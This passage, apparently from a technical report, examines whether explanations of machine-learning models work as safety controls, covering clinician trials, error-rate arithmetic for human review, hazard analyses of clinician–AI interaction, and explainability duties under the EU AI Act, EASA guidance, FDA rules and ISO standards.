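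Two experts raised a problem with the certification process. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and they assume the evidence is correct. But an honest manufacturer using an explanation method could unknowingly submit incorrect evidence. Someone would then have to check how the manufacturer produced the explanation, and certifiers may lack the expertise to do this.

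Another expert pointed out that engineers usually assume one test case can represent many similar ones. This is hard to justify for a neural network, because nobody knows which cases it treats as similar. The same objection applies to local explanations, because a sensible heat map for one X-ray is weak evidence about the next.

Fresz and colleagues found the interviewees through their own contacts, and every interviewee lived in or came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers believe that more interviews with similar experts would have added nothing. That may be true, but certifiers elsewhere may think differently. The interviews are better evidence of how practitioners use explanations than of how often explanations work.

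### When an explanation reveals no fault

An explanation that points to a fault is informative, but one that reveals no fault is only weak evidence that the model is sound. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 contain a serious shortcut. Reviewers who use explanations catch 8 of the 20, and wrongly flag 8 of the 80 sound models. A flagged model therefore has a 50% chance of being faulty, up from 20% before the review. Of the 84 models that the reviewers clear, 12 are faulty, so a cleared model still has about a 14% chance of being faulty.

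If an explanation suggests that a model relies on a feature it should not use, the developer can also test this by changing the feature, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays. The developer cannot run an equivalent test when explanations reveal no fault, because there is no particular feature to change.

A clean result would be stronger evidence if reviewers rarely missed faults. If they caught 19 of the 20 faulty models and still flagged 8 sound ones as faulty, a cleared model would have about a 1.4% chance of being faulty. A team should therefore measure its own detection rate before using a clean result as evidence in a safety case.

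The ventilator team could do so by planting shortcuts in copies of its training data, for example by altering the ventilator mode in the records of patients who were about to be extubated. It would train a model on each copy and give reviewers these models mixed with others trained on unaltered data, without telling them which are which. If the reviewers caught 29 planted shortcuts in a row, that would be good evidence that they can find shortcuts of this kind, because reviewers who normally catch only 90% of them would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. It would not show that they can find kinds of shortcuts that the team did not think to plant.

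## Whether explanations help users catch wrong outputs

Some faults get past developers, so users have to catch the wrong outputs that result. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Automation bias leads people to accept wrong outputs, while algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it is right, leads them to reject right ones. An explanation that only makes people more trusting, or only more suspicious, reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

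### The error rate after human review

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and r the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

The term p(1 − d) is the share of outputs that are wrong and get past the reviewer, and (1 − p)r is the share that are right but that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

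Suppose, with invented figures, that the ventilator adviser is wrong 5% of the time. Without explanations, clinicians correct 40% of its wrong advice and override 1% of its right advice. Explanations make them more critical, so they correct 60% of the wrong advice but also override 4% of the right advice.

Without explanations: 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.95%

With explanations: 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 5.8%

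The clinicians now catch 50% more of the wrong outputs, but patients would be better off if nobody reviewed the advice, because the adviser alone is wrong only 5% of the time. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so to reduce total errors, an explanation has to raise d, the share of wrong outputs that users catch, by more than 19 times as much as it raises r, the share of right outputs that they reject.

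Whether explanations reduce errors depends on how often the model is wrong. If it were wrong 20% of the time, the same explanations would reduce errors from 12.8% to 11.2%, and they would break even if it were wrong about 13% of the time. A team therefore can't assume that an explanation that helped people supervise a poor model will help them supervise a good one.

The formula also counts every error equally. In the example, explanations reduce the wrong outputs that users accept from 3% to 2% of all cases, but increase the right outputs that users override from 0.95% to 3.8%. Explanations would still reduce total harm if accepting a wrong output did more than 2.85 times as much harm as overriding a right one. For the ventilator adviser, the team would have to consider each direction of error separately, because overriding a right "continue" can lead to the same early removal of the tube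 as accepting a wrong "ready".

### Clinicians who saw a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a model with a known fault. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

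Each clinician judged two patients without help and six with a model's prediction. Three of those predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

The explanations were heat maps over the X-rays. Malcom and Smith's article from the researchers' university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes one biased model that rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

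Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm from the biased model. Clinicians who saw them did 2.3 points better than those who saw the biased predictions alone, so on the best estimate about four-fifths of the loss caused by the model remained. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment can't rule out a useful benefit, since 7.2 points would be almost two-thirds of the loss.

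A clinician can recognise a heat map over the bones as a warning only if they know that the map shows what influenced the prediction and realise that thin bones are a sign of age rather than pneumonia. Jabbour similarly says in Malcom and Smith's article that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A separate warning might help, as it did alongside a concept-based explanation in the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues.

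### Faster agreement and more overrides

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) report signs of both a harmful and a helpful effect in the same experiment. They asked 23 healthcare professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET scored the severity of each patient's illness from 0 to 3 and recommended admission for scores above 1.

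For the first five patients, participants saw only the recommendation and the score. For the other five, they also saw an explanation: a plot of where the patient stood among the patients used to develop the tool, and a SHAP bar chart of the readings that contributed to the score.

CORONET wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each set. Both needed admission for reasons related to their cancer treatment, which the tool does not consider. Eight of the 23 participants (35%) overrode the wrong recommendation shown without an explanation, and 12 (52%) overrode the one shown with an explanation.

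This is one of the more favourable results for explanations, but the difference is only four people. The two cases also involved different patients, and everyone saw the one without an explanation first. The researchers tried to make the cases equally difficult, but one may have been easier to recognise as an emergency.

The SHAP chart couldn't have shown participants what had gone wrong, because it displayed the influence of the readings the tool used, and the mistake came from a danger the tool didn't check for. An on-screen warning such as "This tool does not check for cancer emergencies" might have been more useful, though nobody tested one.

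Wysocki and colleagues also timed the decisions.

| Participant's decision | Median time without explanation | Median time with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

The researchers interpret the faster agreement as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. They interpret the slower disagreement as a sign that explanations reduced automation bias by making people think longer. Only the faster agreement was statistically significant, and participants may have sped up because they had got used to the layout or lost interest by the sixth patient. Nine of them spent less than six minutes in total on the ten patients. The researchers acknowledge that their questionnaire could not distinguish between these possibilities.

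When the tool was right, participants agreed with it in about 88% of decisions, so r was roughly 0.12. If explanations did not change r, the formula implies that review by these participants would reduce errors only if the tool were wrong more than about a quarter of the time without explanations, or a fifth with them. This calculation may underrate the participants, because two oncologists decided which answers were correct, and other professionals might reasonably disagree with them.

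Beforehand, 20 of the 23 participants said they wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. But the explanations did not significantly change their trust, their satisfaction or their understanding of the tool. For 57% of participants, the explanations made no difference to how well they understood when and why the tool was wrong, and 17% understood this less well afterwards. The most promising response was that just over half found the tool more helpful with an explanation when they were unsure what to do, though 22% found it less helpful and the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

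### Other trials, and what clinicians say about explanations

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the map always came last.

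Explanations accompanied increases in accuracy of 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points in this study and the one by Jabbour and colleagues. None of these increases is clearly distinguishable from chance. The predictions themselves affected accuracy more, including when biased predictions reduced it.

The review also describes a more favourable experiment, which randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanation methods. Counterfactual images did better than the other two methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

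Surveying users about an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring how it affects their decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reports an experiment on sepsis treatment in which doctors rated the usefulness of explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.22, and senior doctors gave 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained suggestions.

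### How a team could measure reliance

Like the tests on developers, a trial of how much users rely on advice needs a control group that sees only the advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial with such a group, in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments. One group saw only a diagnosis from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Another saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, and another saw the model's written reasoning.

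The presence of an explanation may affect users' confidence more than its content. A team can test for this with fake explanations, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did for ten cases. The study shuffled which patient feature went with which contribution to the recommended dose, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians are as confident with a fake explanation as with a real one, their confidence does not come from the explanation's information about the model.

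Measuring both d and r takes many decisions. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 95 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d from 40% to 60%. It needs about 420 right outputs in each group to detect a rise in r from 1% to 4%, and more if the same clinicians make many of the decisions. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would need about 1,900 cases to produce 95 wrong outputs, so researchers usually add more wrong outputs deliberately.

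Planting errors makes a trial affordable but may also make participants more alert. In the CORONET study, one in five recommendations was wrong, and half of the predictions that Jabbour's participants saw came from a biased model. Wysocki and colleagues cite research linking automation bias to consistently accurate models, so clinicians may catch fewer errors on a ward where errors are rare. A team should estimate d and r separately in the trial, put them into the formula with the error rate it expects in use, and check them again after release.

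The earlier requirement on clinicians' understanding asked them to find planted errors in the displayed readings. A clinician who called every reading wrong would pass. The ventilator team could add this requirement:

In a randomised trial, clinicians who see the three readings have a lower final error rate than clinicians who see only the advice. The team calculates both rates using the share of the adviser's outputs expected to be wrong.

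### A hazard analysis of AI-assisted diagnosis

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to work out how a clinician and a diagnostic system could reach a bad decision together. They deliberately excluded poor data and faulty algorithms. The losses they wanted to prevent were harm to the patient, late or incorrect treatment, unreliable diagnoses and loss of the clinician's trust. They listed five hazards:

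- The clinician relies too heavily on the system.
- The clinician is averse to using it.
- Its explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
- Communication between clinician and system breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding does not match the system's output.

Under the definitions used here, all five entries are hazard causes. The system hazard is that a patient has a wrong diagnosis, or none. The difference matters because Hagiwara and colleagues derive their safety constraints by reversing each entry. Reversing the first entry gives "Clinician must not rely too heavily" on the system, which a designer can't test without knowing how much reliance is too much.

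They then examined five control actions: the system gives a diagnosis, the clinician asks for clarification, the system explains itself, the clinician verifies the diagnosis, and the clinician decides. They identified 12 unsafe control actions. For example, the system may give a misleading diagnosis or an incomplete explanation, and the clinician may fail to check the output or may ignore it.

Hagiwara and colleagues constructed 22 loss scenarios to explain how these failures could happen. In one, an explanation is technically correct but doesn't fit how the clinician thinks about the disease, so the clinician misreads it. The scenarios cover limits of the algorithm and computing resources, gaps in the interface, and clinicians' trust, with most attention given to the interface and trust. Hagiwara and colleagues say that their scenarios "cover the full space" of relevant failures, but it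 is safer to rely on their acknowledgement that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness.

From the unsafe control actions they derived six guidelines, and they built a prototype screen to show how a designer could apply them.

| Guideline | Problem it addresses | Feature of the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Make explanations clear | Clinicians misread unclear or misleading explanations | Structured panels and a short summary by a language model |
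| Show the system's status and reliability | Clinicians misread late or uncertain outputs | Progress indicator and confidence score |
| Explain more on request | Clinicians understand only part of the reasoning | Buttons and prompts for further explanation |
| Encourage appropriate trust | Clinicians rely too much or too little on the system | Reminders to verify and reflect |
| Keep explanations consistent | Conflicting explanations reduce trust | Score for agreement between explanation methods |
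| Limit mental effort | Clinicians tire or review outputs poorly | Simple layout, with details on demand |

A designer can trace each feature back to an unsafe control action, which makes it easier to see what protection would be lost if the feature were removed. But the features can undermine one another. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may read only the language model's summary, and that separate scores for confidence and agreement may add to their mental effort. No clinician has yet tested the prototype, so it isn't known whether the reminders would improve decisions or whether clinicians would just click through them.

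### Whether disagreement between explanations predicts error

The agreement score is the most original part of the prototype. Hagiwara and colleagues propose that the clinician should look more carefully if two explanation methods disagree about why a model reached its answer. They tried this on 40 images from a public collection of moles and melanomas, using AlexNet, an early image-recognition network.

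They compared saliency maps from Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. They turned each map into a highlighted region and divided the area that both regions shared by the total area that either covered:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average score was 0.13, where 1 means that the regions are identical. If two regions of equal size have this score, each shares only about 23% of its area with the other. Two ways of scoring medical concepts, TCAV and an adaptation of SHAP, had an average similarity of 0.70. That similarity was calculated with a different measure, so it does not show that the concept methods were more consistent than the saliency maps.

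The low overlap is a good reason not to rely on a single saliency map, but it doesn't show that disagreement between maps can warn of a wrong diagnosis. The study defines low agreement as 0.4 or less, a limit three times the average overlap. Given the reported average and variance, at least 33 of the 40 images must have fallen below that limit. Warning about that many images would give clinicians little help in choosing which to check.

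In the study's own example, the network confidently classified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and the overlap between the two methods was 0.363. This was nearly three times the average, so the methods agreed unusually well on an image that the network got wrong. Hagiwara and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a low score that should prompt the clinician to check.

They did not check whether the network made more errors on images where the two methods agreed less, although the 40 images had known diagnoses. They found that many of the low-agreement images contained ambiguous or complex patterns, which is some reason to expect more errors on them. But Grad-CAM tends to highlight broad patches, while integrated gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels, so their maps can overlap poorly even on images the network classifies easily.

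Agreement between explanation methods can also be misleading. If a skin cancer detector relied on surgeons' violet ink, two faithful methods would agree closely because both would highlight the ink. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that methods can agree when the model is biased, and that disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the diagnosis is wrong. They present the agreement score as one signal among several.

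A developer could test the score by running the model on images with known diagnoses and comparing the error rates at high and low agreement. The score would also have to provide information beyond the model's own confidence, which takes less computation.

A good warning could make explanations more useful because, under the formula, explanations help more where errors are common. Suppose that the invented ventilator adviser gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and that a warning flags 125 outputs, including 30 of the wrong ones. If clinicians see explanations only for those 125, and otherwise behave as before, the final error rate is about 3.6%, compared with 3.95% with no explanations and 5.8% with explanations for every output.

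### Hazards that explanations add

A control can create new dangers. The medical device standard ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider any new risks that a control introduces, as Elia, Lopez and colleagues (2025) note in *MQG4AI*, a method for managing the quality of AI systems. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that some risk management measures are sources of risk. A team that adds an explanation to a screen should therefore list the explanation's possible failures as hazards.

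| Hazard cause | Possible control |
|---|---|
| The explanation is unfaithful or unstable | Test it against the model, and withhold it if it fails |
| The intended reader cannot understand it | Test it with those readers before release |
| It gives the reader false confidence | Ask for the reader's own judgement before showing the advice |
| It overloads the reader | Show a few items, with the rest on request |
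| Someone selects explanations in order to mislead | Fix the selection rule in advance, and let outsiders query the model |
| It reveals private data | Keep training records off the screen, and limit repeated queries |

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation, in which a bank cites "employment stability" when it refuses a loan, although its model does not use that information. The paper adds that approximate SHAP explanations can change from one run to the next. To control this risk, Elia and colleagues propose scoring SHAP and LIME explanations for faithfulness and robustness. The score works as a control only if the team sets a minimum and decides what the screen will show when an explanation falls below it.

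**Unreadable explanations.** People may trust an explanation because they can't understand it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which participants watched videos of three robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One robot showed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was.

Participants with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking and expected to be able to use them later, even if they made no sense now. Participants without that background thought the numbers were a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. The researchers had not intended to mislead anyone and found the effect only by running the study. The study measured impressions rather than decisions, so it does not show that participants would have followed the robot's bad advice.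 Still, the result is a strong reason to test explanations on experts as well as lay people, since both groups were overconfident.

A readable explanation can also make people think they understand a model better than they do. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who sees that a prediction about reoffending depends mainly on the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record. The judge rejects a plea agreement because of this list, which doesn't make clear that the model predicted a low risk.

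Asking users for their own judgement before showing the advice gives them something to compare it with. The hard limit suggested for the ventilator adviser does this by withholding a "ready" result until the clinician enters examination findings. This takes time with every patient, including the many for whom the advice is right. Ehsan and Riedl suggest letting users explore "what if" questions and training both designers and users to recognise misplaced trust, but they have not tested whether either measure works.

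Too much detail can make people reject good advice. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a credit officer receives SHAP scores for 20 features, does not understand them, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Unneeded explanations also cost money. At one cent each, explaining 100 million card transactions a day would cost $1 million a day, and most of the explanations would be for transactions the bank had not suspected of fraud.

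Several explanations of the same output can be true, so an organisation can manipulate users by publishing the most convenient one. Martens and colleagues describe a car manufacturer that blames a crash on the state of the road and leaves out the car's delayed braking. A bank could similarly discard every counterfactual explanation that mentions the applicant's gender. Checking each published explanation for faithfulness would not reveal the omission. An outsider would need to query the model directly or see the explanations the organisation withheld.

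Explanations can leak private data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies. Researchers have used explanations to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, to infer sensitive facts about people, and to reconstruct a whole training set. Explanations based on examples are an obvious danger because they may display real records. For instance, a prototype on the ventilator adviser's screen could show one patient's details to staff treating another.

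The hospital could restrict prototypes and influential examples to authorised developers, and give bedside staff feature attributions for the current patient. Attributions can leak information too, particularly when someone can request many of them, so the hospital should limit and record requests. These restrictions conflict with the control for manipulation, which requires that outsiders can query the model freely. One compromise is to let an independent investigator run queries on the hospital's computers and take away the findings but not the patient records.

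## What regulators and standards ask to have explained

The law may require different explanations from the ones a team has chosen to control its hazards. Some rules are hazard-based and require developers to identify hazards and choose controls, which could include explanations. Other rules are general and require an explanation for every system or decision of a certain kind, whether or not it would prevent any harm. For example, the ventilator team could rely on a blood oxygen alarm for item A without providing an explanation under a hazard-based rule, but would still have to provide one under a general rule, however well the alarm worked.

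### Four duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, if that use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, both the stated purpose of such a product or component and the ways it could realistically fail can make it high-risk. A developer may therefore need a hazard analysis just to find out which duties apply.

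**Article 9** takes a hazard-based approach. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must then choose measures in an order close to the ISO/IEC ranking, with safer design first. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design or technical information. For example, it does not cover a hospital's staff shortage, although the provider may have to design for users who are tired because of it.

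**Article 13** requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous and, "where applicable", its technical ability to explain its output. A provider whose system has no such ability can apparently still comply, as long as deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

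**Article 14**, on human oversight, applies to every high-risk system, but the measures it requires depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak control for item E, because a clinician who knows about automation bias may still not check the advice.

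**Article 86**, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and learn the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 86*, the official online text, adds that the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

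The right applies whether or not anyone has listed a hazard, because it depends on the decision and on the person's own view of its effects. It also covers cases in which a human made the final decision. But it does not require an explanation of how the model computed its output. A bank might comply by telling a rejected applicant that a model scored her application, that an employee followed the score, and which facts about her mattered most.

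### When the duties apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 9, 13 and 14 without rewording them. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the Annex III delay mainly to late technical standards. Developers need those standards to learn what phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" mean in practice.

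The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). But it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet, because the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

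A second obstacle, which may last longer, is that the amended Article 111 exempts those who supply or use a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every Annex III system now on sale, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A court might read the provisions more generously, but until one does, a job applicant whom a model helped to reject in 2026 cannot count on receiving an explanation.

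The amendment also allows the Commission to limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for a product if the law for its sector gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists several guidelines due at about the same time, including one on how to combine the Act's risk management with that required by a sector's own law. The dates are set, but manufacturers do not yet know everything their duties will include.

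### Aviation: explanations by recipient and time

Aviation law is in a part of Annex I to which Articles 9, 13 and 14 do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendment extended this obligation to seven more articles of EU aviation law and left the existing approval authorities in charge.

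The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations by who needs them and when. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning places "development and post-operations" explainability under AI assurance, the work of showing that a system is sound, and "operational" explainability under human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

For explanations used during development and after operations, a company seeking approval identifies everyone other than the end users who needs one, such as engineers, authorities and accident investigators. It describes what each group needs and documents the methods for providing it. The system must also record enough data for someone to explain its behaviour later. For explanations used during operations, the company decides which outputs the end users need explained, in how much detail and when, given the urgency of the situation.

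Suppose that a cockpit tool recommends a diversion airport after an engine problem. Several people might need that recommendation explained, and a single explanation screen would serve at most one of them well. The pilot has only seconds to read it, and might need just the runway length and the weather that favoured that airport. An investigator with months to work needs the recorded inputs, the software version and the alternatives that the tool rejected. An engineer might need to know before approval whether the tool favours certain airports merely because they appear most often in its training data.

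The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now drafting rules on the same subject. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. The first proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have and adjusts the required level of assurance according to their effect on safety.

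In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA said the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. This is close to a hazard-based approach, but the analysis begins with a person and a task. A team using EASA's approach would probably include the investigator in item F. It could still miss item C, because a team can list "the developer" as a recipient without realizing that the developer should ask about one hospital's ventilator modes.

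When a regulator becomes involved also affects what an explanation can achieve. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, notes that the US aviation regulator generally takes part early in development, whereas the road safety regulator more often does so near the end. If an explanation reveals a shortcut early, developers can still change the training data with modest effort.

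### Medicine: a test for exemption and a guide to hazards

In the United States, explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program at all. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
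2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them.

The FDA published final guidance on these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The 2022 version recommended a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. It also recommended showing clinicians relevant information about the individual patient, including which data are missing. It treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, partly because people in a hurry are more prone to automation bias.

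The fourth condition gives developers a commercial reason to build software that clinicians can follow, but it has little to do with how dangerous the software is. The logistic regression that learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was readable, so it might have met the condition despite its dangerous rule. Because exempt software needs no FDA review, no regulator checks in advance whether clinicians can review its reasoning.

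The National Academies committee notes that relying on a medical practitioner to keep the patient safe differs from practice in many other safety-critical fields, where developers must demonstrate safety before deployment and without human intervention. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, most of the harm from biased predictions remained despite heat maps, which supports the concern about relying on practitioners.

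ISO 14971 takes a hazard-based approach, in which manufacturers identify hazards, estimate the risks, choose controls and verify that the controls work. The standard was not written with machine learning in mind, so two standards bodies, the American AAMI and the British BSI, published a guide, BS/AAMI 34971, in 2023. The guide keeps the standard's process and adds examples of how machine learning can contribute to harm, covering data management, bias, data security and privacy, overtrust, and systems that continue learning after release. ISO has also been working on an international counterpart.

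Item D fits under bias in this guide, and item E under overtrust. Neither entry requires the manufacturer to explain anything, but a manufacturer that chooses an explanation as a control must verify that it is effective, a stricter requirement than any in Article 13. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 similarly start from hazards and their causes.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, covers explainability in all industries. It starts from the objectives of different groups, including developers, policymakers and end users, and describes methods that could meet those objectives at each stage of a system's life. The British guidance, with its six types of explanation, takes a similar approach. ISO issues a technical specification instead of a full standard when a subject is still developing.

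TS 6254 can help a team decide which explanation supplies the knowledge a person needs, the last of the five questions. It is less useful for the first question, because a group's objective does not identify a hazard cause. It also sets no minimum for faithfulness or understanding, so a company's claim to follow it does not show that the company's explanations work.

### The rules compared

The entries for EASA follow its 2024 concept paper, and its final rules may differ.

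| Rule | Recipient | Content | Timing | Trigger | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider and assessors | Risks and the measures against them | Throughout the system's life | An identified risk | Risk records, and tests against limits set in advance |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits, how to interpret outputs | On delivery | High-risk status | Instructions for use |
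| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Its limits and the meaning of its outputs | During use | High-risk status, with measures scaled to risk | Documented oversight measures |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision, on request | A decision the person considers harmful | The explanation itself |
| EASA, development and post-operations | Engineers, authorities, investigators | How the system produces its outputs | Before approval and after an incident | The recipient's need | Documented needs and methods, recorded data |
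| EASA, operational | Pilots and other end users | What they need to judge an output | During operation | The user's task | Documented design of the explanations |
| FDA test | Clinician | The basis of a recommendation | Before acting on it | A claim that the software is not a device | None submitted in advance |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Whoever can control the hazard | Whatever controls it | Any stage | An identified hazard | Verification that the control works |
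| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Any interested group | Whatever meets the group's objective | Any stage | The group's objective | None specified |

Only Article 9 and BS/AAMI 34971 derive the explanation from an identified hazard, and even they don't guarantee that an explanation will result. The National Academies committee describes the usual order of work as hazard analysis, risk assessment, mitigations and then safety requirements. It mentions interpretability only later, among the techniques for checking machine learning components.

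### The ventilator adviser under EU and US rules

In the EU, the adviser would be a medical device because it is software that informs treatment. Device law puts such software in a higher class if a wrong decision could seriously harm or kill someone. An outside body would have to assess the adviser, so it would be high-risk under the AI Act. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices must still comply by 2 August 2028, although the amendment removed machinery from the high-risk regime.

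In the US, the adviser would very probably fail the fourth condition, because a clinician cannot follow a convolutional network. The clinician could not learn from DeepLIFT scores why the patient should come off the ventilator. Replacing the network with a short decision tree might satisfy that condition. But the adviser could still be a device, because it analyses measurements from monitors and ventilators. The FDA would then review its safety and effectiveness before sale, and would expect the manufacturer to manage risks much as ISO 14971 describes.

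| Item | What EU rules would demand | What US rules would demand | What both leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tube removed too early | Risk controls under device law and Article 9 | Risk controls, reviewed before sale | How many wrong "ready" results are acceptable |
| B. Tube removed too late | The same | The same | Whether a clinician must see a reason for each "continue" |
| C. Shortcut peculiar to one hospital | Testing suited to the intended use | Evidence of performance in the intended patients | Whether anyone must search for shortcuts that nobody suspects |
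| D. Worse for a rare group | Representative data and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | Results for subgroups, which draft FDA guidance of 2025 recommends | How small a group can be before the developer may ignore it |
| E. Clinician does not check | Oversight measures that address automation bias | Usability testing where a user's mistake could cause serious harm | How often clinicians must catch wrong advice |
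| F. Nobody can reconstruct an output | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Investigation and reporting of serious incidents | Whether the records must include all 25 inputs and the model version |

The last column contains most of what the team would need to write an explainability requirement. Neither set of rules specifies how faithful an explanation has to be or what share of clinicians must understand it, so the team would have to set those limits itself and defend them to the assessor.

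The AI Act's transitional rule could also discourage repairs. The exemption for older products covers a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that sold one adviser before August 2028 could continue to sell identical ones without meeting the new requirements. If it discovered the shortcut in item C and redesigned the model, the redesigned adviser could have to meet the full requirements. Device law would still oblige the manufacturer to deal with a known danger, but a manufacturer that was unsure whether a danger existed would have a reason not to look for one.

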